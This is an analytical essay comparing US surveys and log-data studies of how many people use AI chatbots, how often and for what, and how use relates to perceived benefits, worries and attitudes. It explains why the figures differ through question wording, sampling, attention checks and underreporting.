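| Brookings (NORC) | Last week of June 2025; 1,163 adults | Use of generative AI for at least one personal purpose | 57% |

The two 65% results may not be independent. Both polls ran on the same five days, and Elon's included an oversample (extra interviews with a group of special interest), so the two results could rest largely on the same interviews.

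### Why don't the totals fit together?

Anyone who has used a chatbot in the past week could also say that they use one, so Pew's figure ought to be the highest in the table. Instead it is the lowest. The results for individual services help to explain why:

| Service | Pew: ever use (February) | Ipsos: past week (March) | Elon: past week (May) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% | 43% |
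| Gemini | 24% | 21% | 38% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% | 19% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% | 9% |

For every service, Ipsos's figure for use in the past week is lower than Pew's figure for people who ever use it, so the two surveys are compatible. Their totals are nearly equal because Ipsos seems to have counted people whom Pew didn't. In Pew's survey, only about 5% of adults used chatbots but not ChatGPT. In the Ipsos survey, 19% had used some AI service that week but not ChatGPT.

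Many of these people had probably come across AI inside another product. In an Ipsos survey, 61% of Copilot users said they had used it within Microsoft products such as Word or Excel, 55% of Meta AI users had used it in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, and 47% of Gemini users had seen an AI summary at the top of Google's search results. Someone who uses AI only in these ways could easily tell Pew that they never use a chatbot.

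Surveys would report many more AI users if more people counted reading search summaries as using AI. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries in search results, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure. At least 11% of adults must therefore read the summaries without using chatbots. But if the 264 Gemini users whom Ipsos asked were typical, only about 10% of adults counted seeing a Google summary as using Gemini that week (47% of 21%). Most people who read the summaries apparently don't think of this as using Gemini.

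Some people may count reading Google's AI summaries as using Gemini, which might explain part of Elon's 38% for Gemini, well above the 24% who told Pew they ever use it. It can't explain why Elon's figure for ChatGPT use is 12 points higher than Ipsos's, because ChatGPT doesn't write Google's summaries. Growth between March and May probably explains little of that gap. Elon's figure for weekly use rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026, which is less than a point a month, so two months would add about two points. Chance could account for a few more points.

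The rest presumably comes from the panels or the layout of the questions. Ipsos, for instance, ended its list of services with the option "I have not used an AI service in the past week", so a hurried respondent could answer the whole question with one click.

The Brookings survey found more users in June 2025 than Pew did eight months later, and the question it asked may also help explain the difference. Of those who used AI for personal purposes, 74% used it for internet searches or web browsing. Asking about purposes like these may remind people of AI that they wouldn't call a chatbot.

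The surveys agree much more on the trend, which is upward. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and its figure for ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Pew changed both questions in 2026, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The older questions asked whether people had "ever used" the tools, which would include someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, but Pew asked them only of people who had heard at least a little about the tools. In the Brookings survey, 40% of adults said they used AI more than they had a year earlier, and 4% said they used it less.

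### How often do people use AI, and for what?

Pew and Ipsos found almost the same share of users but very different shares of daily users. In Pew's survey, 24% of adults used chatbots daily, including 12% who used them several times a day and 4% who used them almost constantly. Ipsos asked people who had used AI in the past week on how many days they had used it, and 16% of them, or 8% of all adults, said six or seven.

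Both results could be right. An office worker who uses Copilot from Monday to Friday might choose "about once a day" in Pew's survey and "2–5 days" in the Ipsos one. About a quarter of all adults were in the "2–5 days" group. The threefold difference shows that a headline about "daily users" means little without the answer options. Heavy use was even rarer. In the Ipsos survey, 62% of users said they had needed AI for just one or two quick tasks on the day they used it most, and 6% said they had relied on it throughout that day.

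In October 2026, Epoch AI's surveys with Ipsos became a monthly tracker with slightly different questions. According to the documentation for *Polling on AI usage* (2026), they now ask about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", which some people may have understood as the last calendar week. The highest answer for frequency is now "5 or more days", so the tracker no longer separates weekday users from people who use AI every day. Respondents also read at the start that "AI service" means consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Comparisons with the March survey therefore need some care, but those between the monthly surveys should be more reliable.

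The surveys found very similar patterns in what people use AI for. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 24% to create or edit images or videos, and 4% for companionship. The Ipsos figures, converted from percentages of users to percentages of all adults, are at least about 40% for information or recommendations, 22% for images and 5% for friendship or companionship. Pew also found that 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support or advice.

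Answers are less consistent when the activity has a vague name. In the Elon poll, 20% of users said they had built their own custom AI agent, but in the Ipsos survey, 9% of users had ever used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously. Building an agent ought to be rarer than using one, so some of Elon's respondents may have meant a chatbot they had given standing instructions.

### How many people use AI at work?

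Estimates of AI use at work range from 18% to 78%, mostly because surveys count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey, which interviews individuals, found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs. The Census Bureau's business survey found that 18% of firms used AI. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce worked for an employer that used AI.

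The share of firms that use AI can be much smaller than the share of workers who use it. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with five workers each, none of which use AI, and one firm with 1,000 workers, half of whom use it. Then 1% of firms use AI, 67% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 33% of workers use it themselves. The American economy shows a less extreme version of this pattern. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide only 27% of jobs, and the largest firms are the most likely to use AI.

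Reported use also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, to more than two and a half times its previous level. A manufacturer that used AI only to write job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

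Surveys that ask individuals about their own work give more similar results. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks in February 2026, close to the Real-Time Population Survey's 41%. Brookings' figure of 21% is much lower partly because it includes retired people and others without a job.

The agreement between Pew and the Real-Time Population Survey is reassuring because their samples are so different. The Real-Time Population Survey draws about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 from an online opt-in panel each quarter (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). The researchers set quotas for characteristics such as age, education and income, and weight the answers to match the government's main labour survey. The results also match government figures that the researchers didn't use in choosing the sample, including working hours and earnings.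 That doesn't prove the panel's use of AI is typical, but its estimate of ChatGPT use was similar to those from other surveys.

### A service that doesn't exist

Some survey respondents tick boxes without reading them, so Epoch AI and Ipsos include a fictitious service in their lists of AI services. Anyone who selects it is probably careless, dishonest or thinking of something else. Ipsos removes these respondents before it delivers the data.

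Epoch AI's data contained no respondents who selected the fictitious service because Ipsos had already removed them, so their absence doesn't show how attentive the panel was. The documentation originally said that no respondent had selected the service. Epoch AI corrected this on December 1, 2026, without changing any of the published percentages.

Listing an invented service, a check similar to Pew's question about licences to operate nuclear submarines, can catch only some careless respondents. The March list named ten services. If one of ten names is invented, someone who ticks two at random has a one in five chance of selecting it. Someone who carelessly ticks the box for not having used AI is never caught, so the check can reduce an inflated estimate of use but can't correct one that is too low.

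A few answers in the March results are still puzzling. Ipsos recorded 25 subscribers to a service called Clarity AI and 32 to Perplexity, a well-known AI search engine. Yet 2% of adults had used Perplexity in the past week, while fewer than 0.5% had used Clarity AI. Some people may have confused Clarity AI with another product. If Clarity AI was the fictitious service, Ipsos didn't remove everyone who selected it in March.

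### Do people hide their AI use?

Attentive respondents may still give false answers because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, even in an anonymous survey. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas looked for this bias by asking 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use of AI and their peers' use. They reasoned that people who are ashamed of a habit will still attribute it to others. About 60% said they used AI themselves, compared with about 90% for their peers.

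The researchers think most of the gap comes from students hiding their use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas puts the true share close to 90%, but acknowledges that the researchers had no records to check this against. They also told 98 other undergraduates about the gap and asked them to explain it. According to The Hechinger Report, some said that admitting to AI use would make a student seem lazy or unable to do the work, and one mentioned fear of expulsion.

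But students may also overestimate how many of their peers use AI. One respondent in the second survey thought a small group of users made it seem that most students relied on AI. The Hechinger Report compares this with drinking, drug use and casual sex, which students often think are more common among their peers than they are. The second survey can't settle this because its participants were guessing at other people's motives.

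The wording of the questions may have produced part of the gap. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% figure as the share of students who believed that the average student uses AI, and Imas similarly describes asking about "a representative friend". This differs from asking students to estimate how many of their peers use AI. If exactly 60% of students used AI and everyone knew it, 60% would report using it themselves, but all of them could truthfully say that the typical student uses it. The survey would then show a gap between 60% and 100% even though no one had lied or misjudged their peers.

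The students' answers about frequency are harder to explain this way. They typically thought their peers used AI four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one day.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a survey conducted from December 2024 to February 2025 at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont. Asked what percentage of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, 474 students gave an average estimate of 64.5%. Of the same students, 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally, which meant a few times a month. By this comparison, students' estimates of their peers' use nearly matched the use they reported themselves.

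But the match depends on what students understood by "regularly". About 37% of the full sample used AI at least a few times a week. If students meant that, they overestimated their peers' use by almost 28 points or underreported their own. If they counted any use at all, they underestimated their peers' use, because 83% of students reported some use during the semester. The Middlebury result is therefore weaker evidence against hiding than it first appears, but it does show that a 30-point gap isn't inevitable.

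The gap between how many people say they use AI and how many they think others do seems to depend on how embarrassing the use is. Contractor and Reyes cite a survey at Dartmouth College in which 66% of students said they frequently used AI to explain difficult concepts and, on average, believed that 72% of their peers did. For drafting essays, the figures were 17% and 63%. If students overestimated AI use just because they saw ChatGPT on so many screens, the gap should be large for both activities. The larger gap for essays could arise because students hide uses that look like cheating, because they think worse of their classmates than of themselves, or both.

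In interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students described concealing AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Eight were comfortable telling certain people, such as close friends. Hiding a screen from an instructor is different from lying in an anonymous survey. But if concealment is common, students see less AI use around them than there really is, so its visibility is less likely to make them overestimate it.

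A list experiment can detect hidden behaviour without asking anyone to guess about their peers. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI to cheat". Participants report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody can tell whether a particular person has admitted to cheating. The estimated share of cheaters is

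$$\text{average count with the longer list} - \text{average count with the shorter list}$$

Students may not admit to cheating with AI when asked directly, so some surveys use a list experiment. Researchers randomly split students into two groups and give both the same list of statements, but add one about cheating with AI to one group's list. Each student reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.3 with the extra statement and 2.0 without it, about 30% have cheated. Nguyen and Goto's *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found AI cheating to be almost three times as common as direct questions indicated.

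Indirect methods sometimes produce less alarming estimates. A researcher Kapoor interviewed for the University of California had surveyed American undergraduates with one and found less AI cheating than earlier reports had suggested. The researcher called the figures conservative because the data were two years old and students had to recognise that they had broken the rules.

All of this evidence comes from students, and most of it concerns coursework, so it can't simply be used to raise the national estimates. An adult who asks Gemini for a recipe has little reason to hide it, and employees may even exaggerate their use. Imas expects overreporting in workplaces that encourage AI. Allen suggests that the bias has changed direction, because workers had a reason to keep quiet about AI when companies worried about security, but executives may now feel pressure to say that their firms use it.

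### What do browsing and chat records show?

Records of actual behaviour, or log data, avoid the errors that poor memory and embarrassment cause in self-reports. Dolan reports in *Most people rarely use AI* (2025) that Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students at two universities and 455 members of the public. AI sites accounted for an average of 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's. Most of the students rarely used AI, and a few made most of the visits to AI sites.

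These percentages are shares of browsing, not of people, and they can make AI use look rarer than it is. Participants made more than 14 million visits, or at least 160 per person per day. At that rate, one percent of a person's browsing is one or two visits a day. A long chatbot conversation may also count as a single visit, while a few minutes of online shopping can produce dozens.

McKinley and colleagues also asked the members of the public how often they used AI. Their answers correlated only moderately with the browsing records, so people who reported more use had often, but not always, visited AI sites more. That may be partly because the records covered only the Chrome browser and left out mobile apps. Someone who talks to ChatGPT on their phone every day could report this accurately and still appear in the data as a non-user. A correlation also can't show whether people report too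 much use or too little, because it would be perfect even if everyone reported exactly twice their real use.

Pew's browsing data have similar gaps. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analysed the web visits of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 13% visited the website of a chatbot or other generative AI tool that month. But Elon's poll from early 2025 found that 52% of adults had used a large language model in a single week.

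Some of that difference may come from people overreporting their use, but much of it probably comes from use that the tracking didn't record. The tracking covered web browsers on devices participants had registered, so it left out apps and many work computers. It would also miss people who used Copilot inside Word or Meta AI inside the WhatsApp app, which the Ipsos survey suggests are common ways to use those services. The 13% is best treated as a minimum.

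The same data confirm that people often come across AI without looking for it. In that month, 58% of participants made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, more than four times the share who visited an AI tool's website. Chapekis and colleagues could not tell whether participants read these summaries.

Chat histories, unlike browsing records, can show what people use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared participants' descriptions of their own use with chatbot conversations they later donated. Participants underreported "oracle" uses, in which people ask a chatbot to answer subjective personal questions, and overreported other uses. When an oracle use was among the three most common in their chats, participants put it near the bottom of their own list or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses.

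Participants also seemed to describe their use in a flattering way. In their own accounts, "deliberator" was the chatbot's second most common role and "decision-maker" its third, but in the records "decision-maker" came first and "deliberator" second to last. Participants may have been embarrassed, or they may have remembered asking for help with a decision but forgotten asking the chatbot to make it. People willing to donate their chats may not be typical, and an automated system sorted the conversations. Still, the results give reason to suspect that surveys such as Pew's underestimate how many people take personal questions to chatbots.

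Chat logs can mislead too, especially about work. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with classifications of conversations from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and found that no two of the four sources agreed closely on which work tasks people use AI for. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have occupations that officially include this task. Without information about users' jobs, a system can classify both a lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper as editors. Survey researchers can ask people what their job is, and can also reach those who never use a chatbot and so leave no logs.

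## Do users find AI useful, and why do many still worry about it?

Most Americans who use chatbots say chatbots make them more productive and better informed, though usually only a little. Few say chatbots make them happier. Many users also worry about AI. In a December 2025 survey described in Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), 77% of Americans said they used AI and 70% were concerned about its growing use, so at least 47% were in both groups.

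Of the plausible explanations, the best supported is that people judge what AI does for them separately from how it affects society. Fear about the future also contributes, but users have complaints about today's tools too.

### Do 30% or 61% find chatbots helpful?

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked the 2,605 chatbot users in its sample whether using chatbots helps or hurts them in five ways. The answers measure perceived usefulness, meaning how much people say a tool helps them, whether or not measured results agree. The survey's topline gives the results as shares of users, while the main report gives them as shares of all adults:

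| | Helps (users) | Hurts (users) | Neither (users) | Helps (all adults) | Hurts (all adults) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | 61% | 9% | 29% | 30% | 5% |
| How informed they are | 58% | 10% | 32% | 28% | 5% |
| Creativity | 43% | 22% | 35% | 21% | 11% |
| Happiness | 16% | 9% | 74% | 8% | 5% |
| Relationships | 13% | 15% | 72% | 6% | 7% |

To convert a share of users into a share of all adults, multiply it by 49%, the share of adults who use chatbots. For productivity and happiness, this gives

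$$0.49 \times 61\% = 30\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.49 \times 16\% = 8\%$$

Pew found that 30% of U.S. adults say chatbots help their productivity, 14% say chatbots neither help nor hurt it, and 5% say chatbots hurt it. Pew didn't ask the other 51% because they don't use chatbots. A headline reporting only the 30% would be accurate, but it might suggest that the other 70% disagree.

The 61% figure has the opposite problem, because it leaves out people who have decided against chatbots. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT because they found it useless would probably tell Pew that they don't use chatbots, and so would not be asked to rate them. When Pew asked non-users about possible reasons for not using chatbots, 60% said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% said privacy concerns were, and 45% said doubts about accuracy were.

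The choice of base also affects trends. If use grew from 49% to 60% of adults and the share of users reporting a productivity benefit stayed the same, the share of all adults reporting one would rise from 30% to 37%, even though chatbots had become no more helpful. If new users were less likely than earlier users to report a benefit, the share among users could fall while the share among all adults rose.

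Among both chatbot users and all adults, many more people say chatbots help their productivity than say chatbots hurt it. But most of the users who reported a benefit said it was small. In total, 61% of users said chatbots help their productivity, with 21% saying "a lot" and 40% saying "a little". Only about 10% of all adults therefore say chatbots help their productivity a lot.

At least 45% of users say chatbots help their productivity but not their happiness. Pew also asked users how much they enjoy using chatbots, and 36% said a great deal or a fair amount, while 25% said not too much or not at all. A fair number of people apparently find chatbots worth using but not much fun.

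### What drawbacks do users report?

For its May 2026 survey, Elon University asked 1,163 users of large language models how AI had affected them. More users reported improvement than decline in all eight abilities and traits that Rainie and Anderson list. For example, 52% said AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills, while 5% said it had worsened it. The figures were 49% to 6% for written communication and 42% to 8% for critical thinking. The gap was smallest for social skills, at 18% to 9%.

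Many users also reported drawbacks. At least some of the time, 51% felt they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39% felt they were cheating. On a separate question, 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

These figures show how many people have had such feelings, not how serious the problem is. Someone who suspected a chatbot of flattery just once could count among the 22%. Taking easy shortcuts is also partly why people use a time-saving tool. Dependence is harder to dismiss, but people who feel dependent don't always think their abilities have suffered. Only 8% of users reported worse critical thinking, so at least 31% felt overly dependent without reporting that decline.

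These feelings have been fairly stable. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025), an Elon University survey of 500 respondents in January 2025, found that 50% of users had felt lazy, 33% too dependent and 21% manipulated. With so few respondents, the rise in dependence from 33% to 39% is barely larger than chance could produce, even before allowing for unequal survey weights.

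The share of users who report harm also varies between surveys. Similar shares said AI benefited their creativity in the Elon survey (45%) and Pew's (43%), but 8% reported harm to it in the Elon survey, compared with 22% in Pew's. Both surveys polled American users within three months of each other, so question wording may explain much of the difference.

Users also have doubts about the answers they get. In a July 2025 YouGov survey of 1,500 American adults, 59% of AI users were concerned about accuracy, 49% about privacy and 39% about becoming too reliant on AI. In the Elon survey, 66% of users said they check AI's answers against other kinds of sources, and 51% had stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed poorly.

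### Do people think AI is good for them but bad for society?

In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked everyone, including people who don't use chatbots, what impact AI would have over the next 20 years on society and on them personally:

| Expected impact | Negative | Equally positive and negative | Positive | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On society | 40% | 31% | 16% | 13% |
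| On themselves | 31% | 27% | 23% | 19% |

Negative answers led by 24 points when people were asked about society but by only 8 when they were asked about themselves. The questions were otherwise identical, so the difference must come from whom people were thinking about. Part of the difference arises because more people were unsure about their own future than about society's.

People also make this distinction when they think about jobs. Among employed Americans, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers told Quinnipiac University in March 2026 that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. Only 30% of employed people feared for their own job, so at least about 40% of workers must expect fewer jobs without fearing for their own. Both expectations can be correct, because if one job in ten disappears, the number of jobs falls but nine in ten workers keep theirs.

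People may also trust themselves with AI more than they trust others. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of respondents who think someone can be trusted to use AI responsibly minus the share who think they can't. The result was +16 points for respondents themselves, +5 for their friends, −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. Similarly, in the Elon survey, many more users thought AI had improved their critical thinking than thought it had worsened it, but 55% of all adults weren't confident that other people would keep the ability to think critically.

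A breakdown by use suggests that even people who use AI a lot separate its benefits from its harms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its respondents in summer 2026 into non-users, light users, who had used AI no more than "a few times" in the past month, and heavy users, who had used it more often. The table gives the shares who expected a positive and a negative impact over the next 10 years:

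| Area | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | 9% / 54% | 14% / 40% | 29% / 29% |
| Education and skills | 14% / 49% | 23% / 42% | 44% / 31% |
| Jobs | 7% / 58% | 10% / 59% | 16% / 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% / 68% | 6% / 69% | 7% / 69% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful than non-users about education, but just as negative about privacy and jobs. Perhaps people who learn with a chatbot can see the benefit for themselves, but find out little about what happens to their data from using it. The figures alone can't show whether heavy use made people more hopeful or hopeful people use AI more.

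There is good evidence that people judge private benefit and public harm separately, but this can't fully explain why people use AI without approving of it. In Pew's survey, people expected more harm than good even for themselves. When Quinnipiac asked about people's own day-to-day lives, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 27% of adults volunteered that they had never used AI tools. Even if all those non-users expected harm, that leaves 28% of adults who expected harm and had used AI, or at least hadn't said they never had.

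### Do people like the tools but dislike the companies?

People can use AI and still dislike the companies that make it. In a national survey in December 2025, Navigator Research found that 49% of Americans used AI at least weekly and 54% were comfortable using it. In July 2026, it polled congressional districts that either party could win and found that 23% of respondents viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably, including 35% very unfavourably.

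Navigator Research's figures on AI use and dislike of the companies come from two separate polls, so it didn't cross-tabulate them. If both polls described the same population, at least 42% of adults would use AI while disliking the companies. That is a reasonable guess, but people in closely contested districts could differ from other Americans, and opinion may have changed between the polls.

In another poll, Navigator Research asked about AI itself. Republicans were more favourable than unfavourable by 17 points and Democrats by 2, while independents were slightly unfavourable. The companies got much worse results, which suggests some of the hostility is towards them rather than their products.

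Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also found little trust in AI companies (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025, using its opt-in panel. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts to do so. The people who used AI every day for both work and personal purposes, about 6% of the sample, trusted AI companies more than others did. But 74% of them still wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed.

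### Are people afraid of the future or unhappy with the present?

Some users say they like AI now but fear what it will become. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 American adults answered questions aloud that spring, and the largest group, 33%, was "concerned but mixed". One 52-year-old man in Ohio said he used AI more and more for work and entertainment. He thought it could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, but he was enjoying it "for now".

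The largest study of this question comes from interviews with Claude users in 159 countries. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked 80,508 people about their hopes and concerns, and Claude then sorted the answers. The table shows what share of all interviewees raised each benefit or harm, and whether they had seen it for themselves or only expected it:

| Benefit | Seen | Expected | Related harm | Seen | Expected |
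| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving time | 37% | 13% | Losing time or getting busier | 17% | 1% |
| Learning | 30% | 3% | Losing the ability to think | 8% | 9% |
| Better decisions | 19% | 3% | Unreliable answers | 29% | 8% |
| Earning more | 19% | 9% | Losing work or income | 4% | 14% |
| Emotional support | 13% | 3% | Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |

Concerns about unreliable answers and wasted time mostly came from experience, while concerns about losing work were mostly about the future. The same people often had both hopes and fears about AI. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

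These interviewees aren't typical of the public, because they already used Claude and accepted an invitation from the company that makes it. They also described their hopes before saying what would go against those hopes, which may have encouraged them to mention both sides. Anthropic argues that this order can't explain everything, because the link between a benefit and its related harm was much stronger for some pairs than for others.

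In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 56% worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of this group said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. But the disruption question doesn't measure whether people are losing the ability to think, and 39% of users in the Elon survey said they were already growing overly dependent on AI.

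People's everyday feelings about AI are calmer than their opinions about its consequences. In the Elon survey, 45% of users said they always or very often felt curious when they thought about AI, while 13% felt anxious that often. People can expect AI to have bad effects without often feeling anxious about it.

Other surveys show that people also object to what AI is doing now. Gallup asked about the present, and far more people chose harm than good. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares the public with people who work on AI. Among its public respondents, 83% thought AI's current impact on society was negative, while 77% expected a negative impact in the longer term. These respondents were much more negative than those in Pew's random sample, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the whole country. Still, if people mainly feared the future, the longer-term figure should have been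 higher.

Fear of the future therefore explains much of the worry about jobs, but not the complaints about accuracy, wasted time or AI companies.

SSRS asked 1,005 Americans in July 2025 how AI would affect 12 human capacities over the next decade, and on every one more people expected harm than benefit. The users surveyed in May 2026 reported mostly improvements in themselves. But the first survey asked all adults about people in general in the future, and the second asked users about themselves now. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters, so asking about the future may have affected the answers less than it seems.

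### Do people use AI because it's put in front of them?

People may use AI they don't much like because an employer or a search engine supplies it, as happens with some AI summaries in search results. More adults read these summaries than use chatbots, but reading a summary because it appears at the top of the results page doesn't show approval.

For chatbots, the evidence is weaker. Pew asked employed adults whether they used chatbots for work tasks, but not whether they had a choice. YouGov found that 12% of AI users had access through their employer and 3% through a school or university, while 81% used free or basic versions. Rainie and Anderson report that 55% of ChatGPT users used it only for personal reasons, 6% only for business, and 39% for both. Among adults who don't work, 49% had used a large language model in the past week. Most ChatGPT users therefore use it at least partly by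 choice. Copilot was the only chatbot in the survey that most of its users didn't use mainly for personal needs.

### Are the benefits too small to outweigh the worries?

Another possibility is that people use AI often but for minor tasks, and that saving a few minutes doesn't outweigh their fears about jobs or privacy. There is good evidence that the tasks are minor, but many people don't use AI often. YouGov found that 36% of users used AI less than once a week, and that the most common purpose, at 58%, was finding facts or quick answers. Pew similarly found that most users who get a productivity benefit get only a small one.

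The idea that small benefits leave people worried is conjecture. A pollster could test it by checking whether people who say chatbots help them "a lot" are less worried than those who say "a little", after accounting for both groups' earlier views of AI. Small benefits could explain why users aren't more enthusiastic, but not what worries them. The benefits also aren't always small. In the Elon survey, 49% of users said AI had played a role in managing a medical condition, and 29% said the same about a major financial decision.

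### Do people adopt AI because others do?

Some people may adopt AI to avoid falling behind, even if they would prefer that everyone used less of it. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. They measured how much parents would pay for a teenager's three-month subscription to a leading AI service, using a design that gave parents a reason to answer truthfully. Each parent considered four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in the region used AI, according to Chicago Booth.

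Parents would pay more for an AI tool when more other teenagers used it. According to BFI's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025), a summary from the University of Chicago, this social pressure outweighed parents' wish to restrict AI in classrooms. Some parents might also have taken the tool's popularity as a sign that it worked well, which would raise demand without any pressure.

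In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students and found that some active users of TikTok and Instagram would prefer the platform not to exist, partly because staying off it is worse when everyone else is on it. Some adults may feel the same about chatbots, especially at work, where one colleague's use can raise the pace expected of everyone. To find out, researchers would have to ask chatbot users not only whether they would give up their own chatbot, but also whether they would rather nobody had one.

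## Does using AI change what people think of it?

People who use chatbots view AI more favourably than people who don't. This is partly because using a chatbot improves people's opinion of it, and sometimes of AI in general, and partly because people who take up chatbots tend to like AI more to begin with. The effects of use are too small to offset the growth in public concern.

### Do people like AI because they use it?

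*Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a large survey of American adults, found that people's concern about AI was related to whether they had used a large language model. It was also related to their trust in science and to whether they favoured caution or unrestricted innovation.

In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, heavy users of AI were generally more positive about it than non-users. In February and March 2026, 72% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. For the effectiveness of government services, 36% of heavy users and 12% of non-users expected a positive impact. The groups hardly differed on some subjects. In each group, 41% expected a negative impact on the creative arts, and that summer 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed new data centres in their area.

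Using AI may make people more favourable to it, or people who already favour it may be quicker to start using it. A third factor could also explain both. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times for *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (2026). They found that people with consistently higher political trust, especially in the European Union, were more positive about AI. Using ChatGPT presumably doesn't make people trust the EU, so some of their attitude to AI probably reflects a broader outlook.

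A Danish study is one of the few that recorded users' opinions of AI before they had a chatbot to use. In spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, researchers asked people in central Denmark whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. In 2024 they asked 5,899 of the same people again, this time also asking whether they had used ChatGPT. Among those who had, 62% had said in 2022 that the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 35% of the others. Using ChatGPT can't have caused this 27-point gap, which existed before its release. The future users were also younger, better educated and more often men.

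Not everyone takes up AI out of enthusiasm, though. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 52% of American school students agreed that they would need to know how to use AI in their later studies, up from 47% a year earlier. The more people use AI because they feel they must, the less we can infer from their use what they think of it.

### What happens when researchers decide who uses a chatbot?

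Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot separates the effect of using it from differences that already existed between people, just as a split ballot isolates the effect of a question's wording.

For *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023. Everyone did three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

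Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to agree that people like them would benefit from AI, and that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. These estimates are rough, because chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points between groups of this size on an opinion that half of people hold.

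All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them and only 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more session, mostly on occasional users. Haslberger and colleagues think complete novices might react more strongly. But people who avoid chatbots might be harder to impress than these participants, who had already shown some interest by opening an account. The researchers also chose tasks that would showcase what ChatGPT could do, and tasks it did badly could have had the opposite effect.

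Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their own jobs. Only about one in ten expected to lose their job to someone with better technological skills. Among women, the share was lower for those who used ChatGPT (7%) than for those who worked without it (13%), but among men it was higher for those who used it (10%, compared with 8%).

The ChatGPT group was nevertheless more supportive of government retraining programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI themselves but thought others might lose. That would fit the way Americans separate their own prospects from society's, but the experiment didn't test the explanation directly. The researchers expect that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025).

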